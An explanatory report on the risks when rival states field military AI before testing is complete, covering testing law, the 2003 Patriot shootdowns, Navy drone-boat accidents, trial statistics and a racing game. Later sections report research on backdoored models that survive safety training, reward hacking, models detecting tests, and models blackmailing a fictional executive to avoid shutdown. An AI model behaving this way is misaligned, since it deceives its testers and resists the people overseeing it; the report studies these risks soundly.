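# Incomplete Testing of Military AI by Rival States: Accidents, Miscalculation and Verification

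## Background: military testing and the risk when a rival skips it

Before relying on new weapons, armed forces test them to learn whether they work, how they fail and whether ordinary troops can use them. A state in a hurry may field a system that uses artificial intelligence (AI) before testing is complete. Any fault that the remaining tests would have found is then still in the system when it enters service, and the first people it harms may be from another country.

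In a hypothetical case, a state sends an armed drone to patrol a disputed mountain border. The drone's software classifies what its camera sees and can fire without waiting for an operator if it classes something as an immediate threat. Engineers tested it on a range in summer, but the ministry skipped the winter trials to save four months. In January the drone mistakes a neighbour's ski patrol, with radio masts on their backs, for a rocket team and fires. The neighbour's commander has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to pull his troops back, shoot down the other drones along the border or shell the base they fly from. He does not know whether anyone ordered the shot. The drone's owners may not know much more, because they have no winter results to show whether the software tends to make this mistake.

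Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raise almost this question in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, should that country treat the shot as a signal from the other side's leaders or as an accident? They grant that this doubt is old, because governments have never fully controlled their soldiers. With a machine, it is also possible that no human intended the act at all. The two states in the example could also switch roles, since each is the other's adversary and has its own reasons to field its systems early and to fear that the other has done so.

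### What test and evaluation is

Test and evaluation ("testing" for short) means the trials and analysis a military uses to find out whether a system works, how it fails and whether it is fit to field. American testing is the easiest to describe because much of its framework is in public law. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the main kinds. Contractors and the government carry out developmental testing while the design can still change, and the results go back to the designers. Before full-rate production or deployment, the government alone carries out operational testing to determine whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well a system configured for combat survives attack and how much damage it does.

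In developmental testing, engineers would fly the border drone over a range, count how often its software tells a lorry from a tank, and rewrite the software if it made too many mistakes. In operational testing, an ordinary unit with ordinary training would use the drone in snow, with radio jamming, and with people on the ground who move as soldiers and shepherds do. A system that does well in the first kind of test can still do badly in the second. Congress wrote the distinction into section 139 of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of US law that governs the military. The section defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to judge a weapon in the hands of "typical military users".

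The same section creates a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the President appoints. The Director and his staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, may report their views directly to the Secretary of Defense, and may only advise on developmental testing. A further section, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, bars contractor employees who worked on a system from running its operational tests, and does not count computer models and simulations alone as operational testing. Before a major programme goes into full production, the Director reports to the Secretary and to Congress. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, the report must assess whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. A weapon can therefore perform well in its tests and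 still receive a poor report because the tests were inadequate.

These rules came out of disputes about bad tests. POGO, a campaign group that investigates government waste, traces the office to 1983, when Congress acted on stories of M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and on embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after a dispute about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* recounts that James Burton, an Air Force officer who supervised tests, believed Army officials were not fully testing the Bradley because they wanted to hide weaknesses that might endanger its budget. That motive did not depend on competition with a foreign rival. Burton ordered a test in which Soviet weapons would hit a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition.

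The office's position has since weakened. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense told it in May 2025 to drop any function not required by statute and to cut its civilian staff. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who now performs the Director's duties, still describes the office's task as timely, rigorous and independent evaluation.

In China, Xi Jinping signed 56 articles of regulations on the testing and assessment of military equipment, which took effect on 10 February 2022, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, told the South China Morning Post that the main purpose was to give the People's Liberation Army the final decision, since it is the consumer of the weapons. The American rules are based on a similar idea, that whoever makes or sells a weapon should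 not be the one to judge it. Neither country's written rules show how thoroughly a particular drone was tested.

Militaries test weapons to learn how they perform in different conditions, as well as whether they are fit to use. One stated aim of DOT&E, the American operational test office, is to let troops plan missions around a weapon's demonstrated performance. A commander who knows that his drone misidentifies people in snow can ground it in those conditions. The fault is more dangerous if he does not know about it, because he may fly the drone anyway.

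AI makes such knowledge harder to get. Most current military AI uses machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It can go wrong when the conditions of use differ from the examples, a difference known as distribution shift. The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental target-recognition program. In a 2021 Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson said the program performed well in perfect conditions, but its performance fell sharply after a subtle change. Air Force Times reports that its accuracy was roughly 25 per cent while it rated its own confidence at 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The Air Force found the fault through testing while the program was still experimental.

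### Five ways to bypass a test

"Bypassed testing" means that a military fields a system without the evidence that proper tests would have given. It takes five forms. The examples below are hypothetical, except the second and fourth, which draw on real events.

- Skipping: an army loads a commercial navigation program onto its armed drones and holds no trial of its own.
- Shortening: the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.
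- Waiving: a minister signs an exemption so that a new target-recognition tool can reach the front before its operational test.
- Testing under unrealistic conditions: testers show a program only the kind of clear image it learned from, which would have left the fault in the Air Force's experiment unseen.
- Ignoring the results: testers report that a drone mistakes ambulances for army lorries, and the general fields it anyway.

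The Osprey figures come from *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), which took them from an official investigation. Investigators blamed "schedule pressures", and the programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The pressure he described came from the budget, as it did with the Bradley.

Some cases are borderline. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, which the Pentagon's head of acquisition later called "acquisition malpractice". Early production risks money, but it counts as bypassed testing only if the aircraft also reach operational units before the tests are done. Shortened testing is also not always reckless, since a country under attack may reasonably prefer a partly tested air defence system this month to a fully tested one next year.

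### The argument in four claims

Horowitz and Scharre set out the argument in January 2021, and Scharre restated it alone that June. He thought military spending on AI was far too small for an "AI arms race" in the usual sense, and that "security dilemma" was a better description. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe, so they respond in kind. A state that fears its rival will field AI first may cut its own testing, and the rival may see this and do the same. Both papers call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety.

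Laid out step by step, the argument makes four claims:

1. Competition leads states to cut testing.
2. Cut testing leaves faults in the systems they field.
3. Those faults cause accidents, or give commanders wrong advice.
4. Rivals or leaders misread what has happened, and escalate.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Every military has an interest in weapons that work, which counts against the first. Horowitz and Scharre themselves noted strong bureaucratic pressure for reliable equipment, and thought that existing institutions might manage the risk with some adaptation. The second fails if the skipped tests would have found nothing, because the system was sound or because they were the wrong tests.

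The third depends on what the system does and on who checks it. Decision-support systems, for example, advise commanders but do not themselves use force. In one US Air Force trial, AI planning tools produced more plans, and faster, but an officer involved said that people would still have to check whether each plan was viable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. In a later experiment, in autumn 2025, the Air Force set tools from half a dozen companies against American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. The tools outperformed the humans in a key piece of the planning, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. AI advice is therefore not necessarily worse than human advice. But these tools were being tested, so the results provide little evidence about a tool that reached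 a headquarters untested.

The evidence against the fourth claim is historical. In *AI and International Security* (2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ioana Puscas concedes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, and that leaders under great tension have more often than not looked for a way out. The study separates the dangers that lie in the technology and its users from those that AI brings to relations between states, and traces how the first kind can contribute to the second. In one of its scenarios, a milder version of the border case, a surveillance drone loses its bearings over cluttered terrain and strays into a neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour may immediately read this as a provocation or an attack.

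Each claim depends on the ones before it, so doubts about them multiply. If, for illustration, each claim had an even chance of holding for a given system when the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. A small chance can still matter if states field enough systems. If each of 500 systems had one chance in a thousand of setting off a crisis in any year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one crisis that year would be about 39 per cent. Nobody has measured these numbers, and Horowitz, Scharre and Puscas base their argument mostly on scenarios and on analogies with older technology.

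Even fully tested military AI will cause some crises. A soldier can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that an autonomous system may do exactly what its designers built it to do and still act in ways no sensible commander would want. The risk added by bypassing testing is therefore the difference between how often systems cause crises with and without full testing.

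### Accident, miscalculation and escalation

The border case helps to separate several terms that writers often confuse. The drone's shot is an accident, because the system caused harm that no commander intended. If the neighbour takes the shot for the opening of an offensive and shells the drone base, that is a miscalculation, a decision based on a wrong estimate of strength, threat or intent. If the neighbour expected the matter to end there but the drone's owner mobilises, that is inadvertent escalation, in which a state's actions make a conflict grow when the state did not expect them to. Puscas draws a similar distinction between accidental escalation, which starts with a misstep or the misuse of a weapon, and inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but misjudges how the other side will take it. She adds that a miscalculation need not lead to escalation. For example,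 the neighbour might wrongly suspect an attack and only put its troops on alert.

States can reduce these dangers between them through two broad approaches, confidence-building measures and arms control. Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information, lower the risk of unintended war without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Arms control goes further because states agree to give up certain weapons or certain uses of them.

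In diplomacy, verification means that one state or a third party gathers evidence on whether another state does what it has declared or promised. Engineers use the word for a military's checks on its own systems, as in the Pentagon's phrase "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The diplomatic sense applies to the question of whether a rival really ran its winter trials, though a hotline can be useful even if nobody can answer that question.

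Sabotage can cause the same kinds of accident as bypassed testing, but the damage is done by an enemy rather than by the owner's decision to do without evidence. A 2023 US National Academies report for the Air Force describes how an enemy could attack an AI system through its training and test data, through the model itself, or by manipulating the surroundings in which it operates. An enemy who corrupts the test data could make a faulty system look sound even to careful testers. Puscas also treats unintended failures and deliberate attacks as different classes of risk, with different defences, though she notes that they often overlap. They would overlap in the mountain border case. A state that dropped its winter trials also gave up a chance to notice that someone had tampered with the software, and after the shooting its own investigators might suspect a hack by the neighbour whose patrol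 the drone had hit.

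## What testing can show, and what stays hidden when it is cut

The winter trials that the ministry skipped in the border case might have revealed the fault that made a ski patrol look like a rocket team. They might also have missed it if there were only a few trials or nobody on the range wore skis. Whether a skipped test would have revealed a fault depends on whether that kind of test can detect it and how often the fault appears.

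### The stages of a test programme

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how government teams should test AI during development. It deals with machine learning, because ordinary software testing is enough for rule-based programs. Testing for the border drone would start with the data, the thousands of labelled pictures from which the software learned to tell a patrol from a rocket team. Testers would check that the labels are right, that nobody has tampered with the pictures, and that the pictures cover the places, seasons and targets the drone will meet in service.

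This check can take little work. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their report for the US Air Force, gives an example close to the border case: a model without any training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold. A clerk who sorted the drone's pictures by month would see that none were from January. If the ministry drops this check, tests of the model probably won't reveal the gap, because engineers usually test a model on pictures they set aside from the same collection.

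The next step is to test the model itself. Engineers can run it on a hundred thousand pictures overnight, which no field trial can match, and count its mistakes. According to the guidebook, an average score is not enough, because a machine-learning model that is nearly always right can still be wildly wrong after a tiny change in the input. In an experiment that the National Academies cite, slight alterations to a stop sign led software to read it as a speed limit sign.

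An artillery shell behaves much more smoothly than a drone that uses machine learning, so testers can fire it at several ranges and estimate what it does in between. The Department of Defense warns that this method makes machine learning look more predictable than it is, so testers should also search for failures, using each result to choose a harder input for the next test. Otherwise they may never try the inputs that cause trouble, which can lie among ordinary ones as well as at the edge of what the drone can do.

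Engineers can also measure the wrong thing. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose contract rewards the maker for catching attacks. Training then pushes the software to sound the alarm too often, perhaps so often that troops cannot use the detector. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper on whether military AI will pursue the goals its makers intend, describes a robot arm trained on human feedback to grasp objects. The arm learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people who scored it.

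Simulation lets testers try situations that they could not stage safely, such as forty unarmed hikers walking towards an armed drone in a blizzard. The National Academies chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force) describes how developers of self-driving cars use simulation to rehearse rare cases, including ones that their cars have met on the road. An army that skips simulation will leave most rare and dangerous situations untested. An army that relies on it too heavily can miss failures, because a drone can pass ten thousand simulated patrols and still fail in real snow if the simulated snow does not glare as real snow does. The simulator therefore needs to be checked too, and Pentagon policy requires this.

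Integration testing checks whether the model works with the camera, radio, flight controls and other aircraft systems. Parts that work alone may fail together. For example, an update to the camera's software can change the pictures enough to disrupt the model. Some designs add a monitor that hands control to a simpler, more dependable program when it detects trouble with the model. This is called runtime assurance. According to the guidebook, testers then also have to check whether the monitor detects trouble in time, whether the handover works, whether the simpler program can do the job, and whether the aircraft has enough power and cooling for all of it. Skipping integration testing leaves these questions open, even if the model scored well on its own.

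Trials with ordinary operators show how people use the drone when they are tired, busy or too trusting. If the drone lets a human cancel its shots, testers would measure how long a lieutenant takes at three in the morning to notice a mistake and press the button. If she needs eight seconds and the drone fires after five, she cannot cancel the shot in time. Engineers cannot find this fault by examining the software, because it works as designed.

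A red team plays the enemy by trying camouflage, decoys and jamming on the drone and looking for ways into its software and training data. The hardest thing for it to find is a backdoor, a fault that an attacker plants and that stays inactive until a trigger appears, such as a particular pattern on a roof. The National Academies say that nobody can test for every possible trigger, and suggest simulating a backdoor attack and checking whether a monitor detects the failure. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, trained models to have backdoors. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived further safety training. So even a good red team will miss some sabotage. If a state drops its red team, its enemies will be the first to search seriously for such weaknesses.

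Testing has to continue after the drone enters service. The Air Force traditionally moved an aircraft through clearly separated stages, from developmental tests to operational tests and then to the troops. The National Academies consider that process unsuitable for AI, because deployed models are certain to meet conditions that were not in their training data. Units therefore have to record what the sensors saw and what the model did, and send the records back so that the model can be retrained and tested again under both old and new conditions. Some developers of self-driving cars do something similar by saving data from moments when the software and the driver disagreed. Collecting these records is harder in war because forward units often lack the bandwidth to send them. In 2023 the National Academies judged that the Air Force was not prepared for such a cycle. Without it, the owners learn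 nothing from near misses, such as a drone almost firing on shepherds in December.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the drone completes 30 winter patrols on a test range without misidentifying anyone. Its owners still cannot conclude that it never will. If the true failure rate per patrol is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly look for the highest *p* that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

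*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials, this 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30 trials without a failure, the bound is 9.5 per cent. This means that a drone that fails on 9.5 per cent of patrols would still have one chance in twenty of passing all 30 trials, not that the tested drone fails that often.

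| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% |

The last column is calculated as 1 − 0.99^*n*. If an army cuts a programme from 300 trials to 30, its chance of missing such a fault rises from 5 per cent to 74. Over 10,000 patrols a year, a failure rate of 1 per cent means about 100 misidentifications and a rate of 0.1 per cent means about 10. Ten may still be too many on a disputed border, but a test range running one trial a day would need more than eight years to complete 3,000 trials.

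A single misidentification in 300 trial patrols raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Engineers will then want to repair the fault, but the repaired drone is, strictly speaking, a new and untested system. How much of the earlier evidence still applies is a matter of judgement, which is easier after tightening a loose wire than after retraining a model.

The bound holds even if failures follow no pattern, so the erratic errors of machine learning do not invalidate it. But the trials must be a fair sample of the conditions of use, and the ministry's were not. If a quarter of the drone's patrols are in snow, and it misidentifies people on 20 per cent of those and on no others, it will fail on 5 per cent of all patrols. Three thousand summer trials would find nothing, and a careless analyst would report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Ten winter trials in snow would find the fault with a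 probability of 89 per cent. A ministry that has to save time therefore loses much less by running fewer summer trials than by dropping the winter ones.

### Why AI strains the method

Snow is an easy case of distribution shift because winter is predictable. The National Academies also describe slow shifts, such as dirt building up on a sensor or changes in the landscape in satellite pictures, and consider detecting them a major challenge. Models cannot reliably detect when a picture is unlike anything in their training data. This weakens the case for runtime assurance, since the monitor has to detect much the same thing before it can take control from the model.

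A model may also have learned a behavior that accomplishes its task only under test conditions. CNAS recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a program to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the program got there every time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program still went to the right-hand end. More trials on the original courses would not have revealed the problem. In war, an enemy will look for such weaknesses and try to create the conditions that expose them.

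Updates make old test results stale, since a result strictly applies only to the version tested. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days. If each version needed 3,000 fresh trials, a team would have to run 100 a day, so it would more likely repeat a standard set of tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for running such tests continuously and notes that the Pentagon lacks comprehensive standard tests of AI safety. Repeated tests are good at showing that a new version has lost an old skill, but worse at finding a new kind of fault, because their designers chose the tasks before that fault existed.

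Weapons also affect one another. Twenty systems on a battlefield form 190 pairs, and updating any one system changes 19 of those pairs. A state can test its own systems together but not with its rival's, because the rival's drones are not available for trials and their software may have changed recently. If each side's patrol drone on the mountain border reacts to the other's movements, nobody will know how the two behave together until they meet.

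### Models that can tell they are in a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to detect that it is being tested, could make test results unrepresentative even when the range looks just like the battlefield to a human. The evidence comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In some tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what its makers intend), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, according to CNAS, which cites the model's published system card. Its predecessor did so less than 10 per cent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed parts of the newer model linked to this awareness, misaligned behaviour became more common.

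The 80 per cent figure covers only some tests of one kind, and a model may mention a possible test without behaving differently because of it. The suppression experiment is better evidence, because the behaviour did change. If a planning model recognised 80 per cent of its tests and always behaved well in those, 300 clean trials would rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent in real use, instead of 1 per cent. If it recognised every test, no number of clean trials would show how it behaves in war.

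This is not much of a worry for the border drone, whose model only labels pictures, but armed forces also use language models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. CNAS recommends test environments that closely copy real national security systems, which should make a test harder for a model to recognise.

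Unrealistic tests can also make a system look worse than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* argues that some warnings about military use of such models rest on tests that do not resemble responsible use. CNAS concedes part of this. In Anthropic's office simulations, leading models regularly blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, and critics reasonably called the scenarios unrealistic. Misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment.

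### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot ran largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust its software, though it was not a machine-learning system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under their protection, with eight successes and one probable success. In the same month of fighting, however, the system classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and another as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

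The Tornado was returning from a mission over Baghdad. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile. Patriot identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio challenge, which the aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures. In a third incident, in which nobody was hurt, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board recorded that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

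Engineers first designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving its ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). On 9 April 2003 the director of the Missile Defense Agency, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, told a Senate panel that the agency was "well along in our goal of demonstrating its reliability". The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes him and reports concerns that the system was still too complex and too poorly tested to deploy.

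One of the three main shortfalls the Defense Science Board found was that the coded identification system, known as Mode IV, had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Exercises are not formal tests, but these gave the same kind of evidence, so the armed forces bypassed testing when they went to war without acting on it.

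Patriot, radar aircraft and warships also lacked the communications to share what they detected, though planners tended to assume that they shared it. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own headquarters. Testing Patriot by itself would not have revealed how isolated a battery could be in a war.

Finally, the software, displays and procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in the Iraq war Patriot engaged only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. In an attack by thousands of missiles with few aircraft nearby, nearly every alarm would be real. In Iraq, the same software would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so an operator who trusted an alarm would have been wrong more than four times in five.

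More trials of the whole system would probably not have exposed the problem. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is a failure rate of about one in 20,000, and testers would need about 60,000 sorties without a failure to rule out a rate that high. But Mode IV performed poorly often enough for the fault to appear in exercise after exercise. Testing one part can reveal a frequent fault long before it combines with others to cause a rare disaster.

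The public evidence does not show whether the Army skipped any specific test. The Board's full report is classified, its summary barely mentions formal testing, and the Board acknowledged that it often lacked enough data to determine exact causes. The case is therefore better evidence about known faults and changed conditions than about skipped tests. The Board wanted Mode IV repaired and operators given more control. By December 2004, the U.S. Army had reported changes to hardware, software and tactics.

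### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to demonstrate the Pentagon's best autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical attention after his rescue.

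A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Nobody has confirmed this on the record, and the Navy and both boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. If the account is right, the accidents came partly from faults in how the systems worked together, which testing either one alone could easily miss. Two other people said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

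In April 2025 the Navy's procurement office for drone boats publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels. One clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. The Navy learned much more from the later trials, which damaged equipment and frightened one captain. If a boat had first accelerated like that beside a rival's patrol vessel, the Navy would have had to explain it to a foreign government during the encounter.

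Finding a fault does not prove that anyone fixed it, and BlackSea was already producing dozens of boats a month. Marine Link's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) gives Saronic's own account of a week-long trial in January 2026, in which eight boats covered more than 4,500 nautical miles and made over 30 autonomous harbour transits. The company ran and paid for the trial. Even 30 faultless transits would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent.

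The Navy has since moved ahead with larger craft. In September 2026 it announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium-sized unmanned vessels (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). By late October one drone boat was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). The 2025 trials involved small, fast boats, so they are weak evidence for or against the larger vessels.

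### Can any amount of testing make a complex system safe?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their owners are. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody expects. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts and interactions. If this is true of military AI, testers can check every fault on their list and still miss a serious accident, because it comes from a combination of faults that nobody thought to try.

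The Patriot shootdowns fit this description well, because identification was poor, the batteries were isolated, procedures were automatic and crews had a minute to decide. Runtime assurance fits it too, because the monitor and backup program that make a model more robust also bring new ways to fail, as the Department of Defense recognises.

In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) accepts that accidents will never disappear entirely, but thinks testing can keep them to an acceptable minimum. He recounts how six F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line in February 2007. The pilots got home and engineers soon fixed the fault. The F-22 is as complex as most weapons, but this failure was not especially rare. If the fault appeared at every crossing, as seems likely, one test flight over the line would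 have found it.

The benefit of testing depends on how common the faults are. Suppose a drone has ten independent faults, each of which appears on 1 per cent of patrols. Without testing, it fails on almost 10 per cent of patrols. If testers run 30 trials and repair every fault they see, the failure rate falls only to about 7 per cent on average. With 300 trials, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the drone instead had a single fault that appeared once in 100,000 patrols, 300 trials would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

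Perrow's objection is strong when applied to that last fault and to the assumption that repairs never create new faults. But it doesn't justify leaving the ten common faults in place, and it wouldn't excuse the ministry if its drone failed on one snow patrol in five. For the rare faults, his argument supports a different remedy, giving people more time and more chances to intervene. A drone that must wait for an operator before firing can still mistake a ski patrol for a rocket team, but the operator has a chance to stop the shot.

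## Why a state would cut testing short

Ten winter trials in snow would probably have exposed the border drone's fault. The ministry dropped them to save four months, and it might do so again if it believed the neighbour was about to field a drone first.

### The race to the bottom

In their paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre describe how such a belief can become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Suppose the ministry hears that the neighbour will have armed drones on the border by spring, so it drops its winter trials and fields its own drones in January. The neighbour had planned a full year of tests, but when its generals see the foreign drones, they decide that they have no time left and drop their trials too. When the ministry learns of this, it concludes that it was right to hurry. This can happen even if neither state wants a war or raises its military budget.

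The pressure to cut testing short may be strongest just before and during wars. Scharre writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Germany developed and used poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas, and that the weapon increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

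Both cases show haste under threat, but neither is evidence that Germany skipped tests it would otherwise have run. The best-documented shortcut in the two papers is the Osprey's, and a funding deadline caused it. The closest examples of rivals cutting corners on safety are commercial. Competition to reach the market seems to have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. So the claim that rivalry leads states to cut testing still depends mostly on analogy and reasoning about incentives.

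Armed forces accept accidents more readily than most employers. According to Scharre, accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020. A general who approves a half-tested drone is taking the kind of risk he already takes in training, and he may not know how large it is. The Osprey programme cut tests that would have measured the danger, so nobody there knowingly accepted 30 deaths in return for a new aircraft. Scharre adds that organisations under pressure can persuade themselves that a risk is smaller than it is, which sociologists have cited as a cause of the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986.

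### A game for two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers helps to show when fear of a rival is enough to make a state cut its tests. Two states each choose full or short testing. The chance of a serious accident is 2 per cent for a fully tested system and 10 per cent for one with short testing. An accident takes 40 points from the state that owns the system and 20 from its rival. If only one state tests short, it fields its system first and gains G, while the other loses L. If both make the same choice, they field at the same time, and neither gains G nor loses L.

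When both test fully, each expects to lose 0.8 points from its own accidents (2 per cent of 40) and 0.4 from the rival's (2 per cent of 20). The other payoffs follow the same way.

| A state's own testing | Rival's testing | Payoff to the state | With G = L = 10 | With G = 2, L = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Full | −0.8 − 0.4 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Short | Full | G − 4 − 0.4 | 5.6 | −2.4 |
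| Full | Short | −L − 0.8 − 2 | −12.8 | −8.8 |
| Short | Short | −4 − 2 | −6 | −6 |

Suppose G and L are both 10. If its rival tests fully, a state scores 5.6 by cutting testing short and −1.2 by testing fully. If its rival cuts testing short, the state scores −6 by doing the same and −12.8 by testing fully. Cutting testing short is 6.8 points better in either case, so both states do it and score −6, although both would have scored −1.2 if they had tested fully. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the rival's testing doesn't help, because a state does better by cutting its own testing short whatever it learns.

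To escape, the states need a bargain they can enforce. The penalty for cutting testing short must be larger than those 6.8 points, or larger than 13.6 if the other side would catch only half of violations. Some bargains may be self-enforcing. *The IAEA Solution* models a technology competition in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange.

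The states may also face the same choice again. If each can see afterwards how the other tested, and a single violation ends cooperation for good, full testing is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 59 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to treating races as prisoner's dilemmas. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If short testing by one state always brought short testing by the other, each state would be choosing between −1.2, when both test fully, and −6, when both cut testing short.

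With G at 2 and L at 6, being first is worth less and the problem changes. A state that expects full testing from its rival does best to test fully as well, since −1.2 beats −2.4. If it expects short testing, it should test short, since −6 beats −8.8. Its choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to the rival testing fully. Full testing is at least as good when

−1.2*p* − 8.8(1 − *p*) ≥ −2.4*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

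which works out at *p* ≥ 0.7. A state has to think its rival at least 70 per cent likely to test fully. At even odds it expects −5.0 from full testing and −4.2 from short testing, so a state with no idea what its rival is doing will cut its tests. Nobody has to punish anyone here, because a state that is confident enough in its rival wants to test fully anyway. Reliable information may be enough.

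Public statements can lower *p* on both sides. In 2021, Scharre reports, the US National Security Commission on AI wrote that Russia and China were likely to field AI systems after less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. An American official who accepted that would put *p* well below 70 per cent. A year earlier Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, had written that the only thing worse than the fear of AI was the fear of not having it. He also called for using AI safely, but a Chinese planner who read him had some reason to think the Americans were in a hurry.

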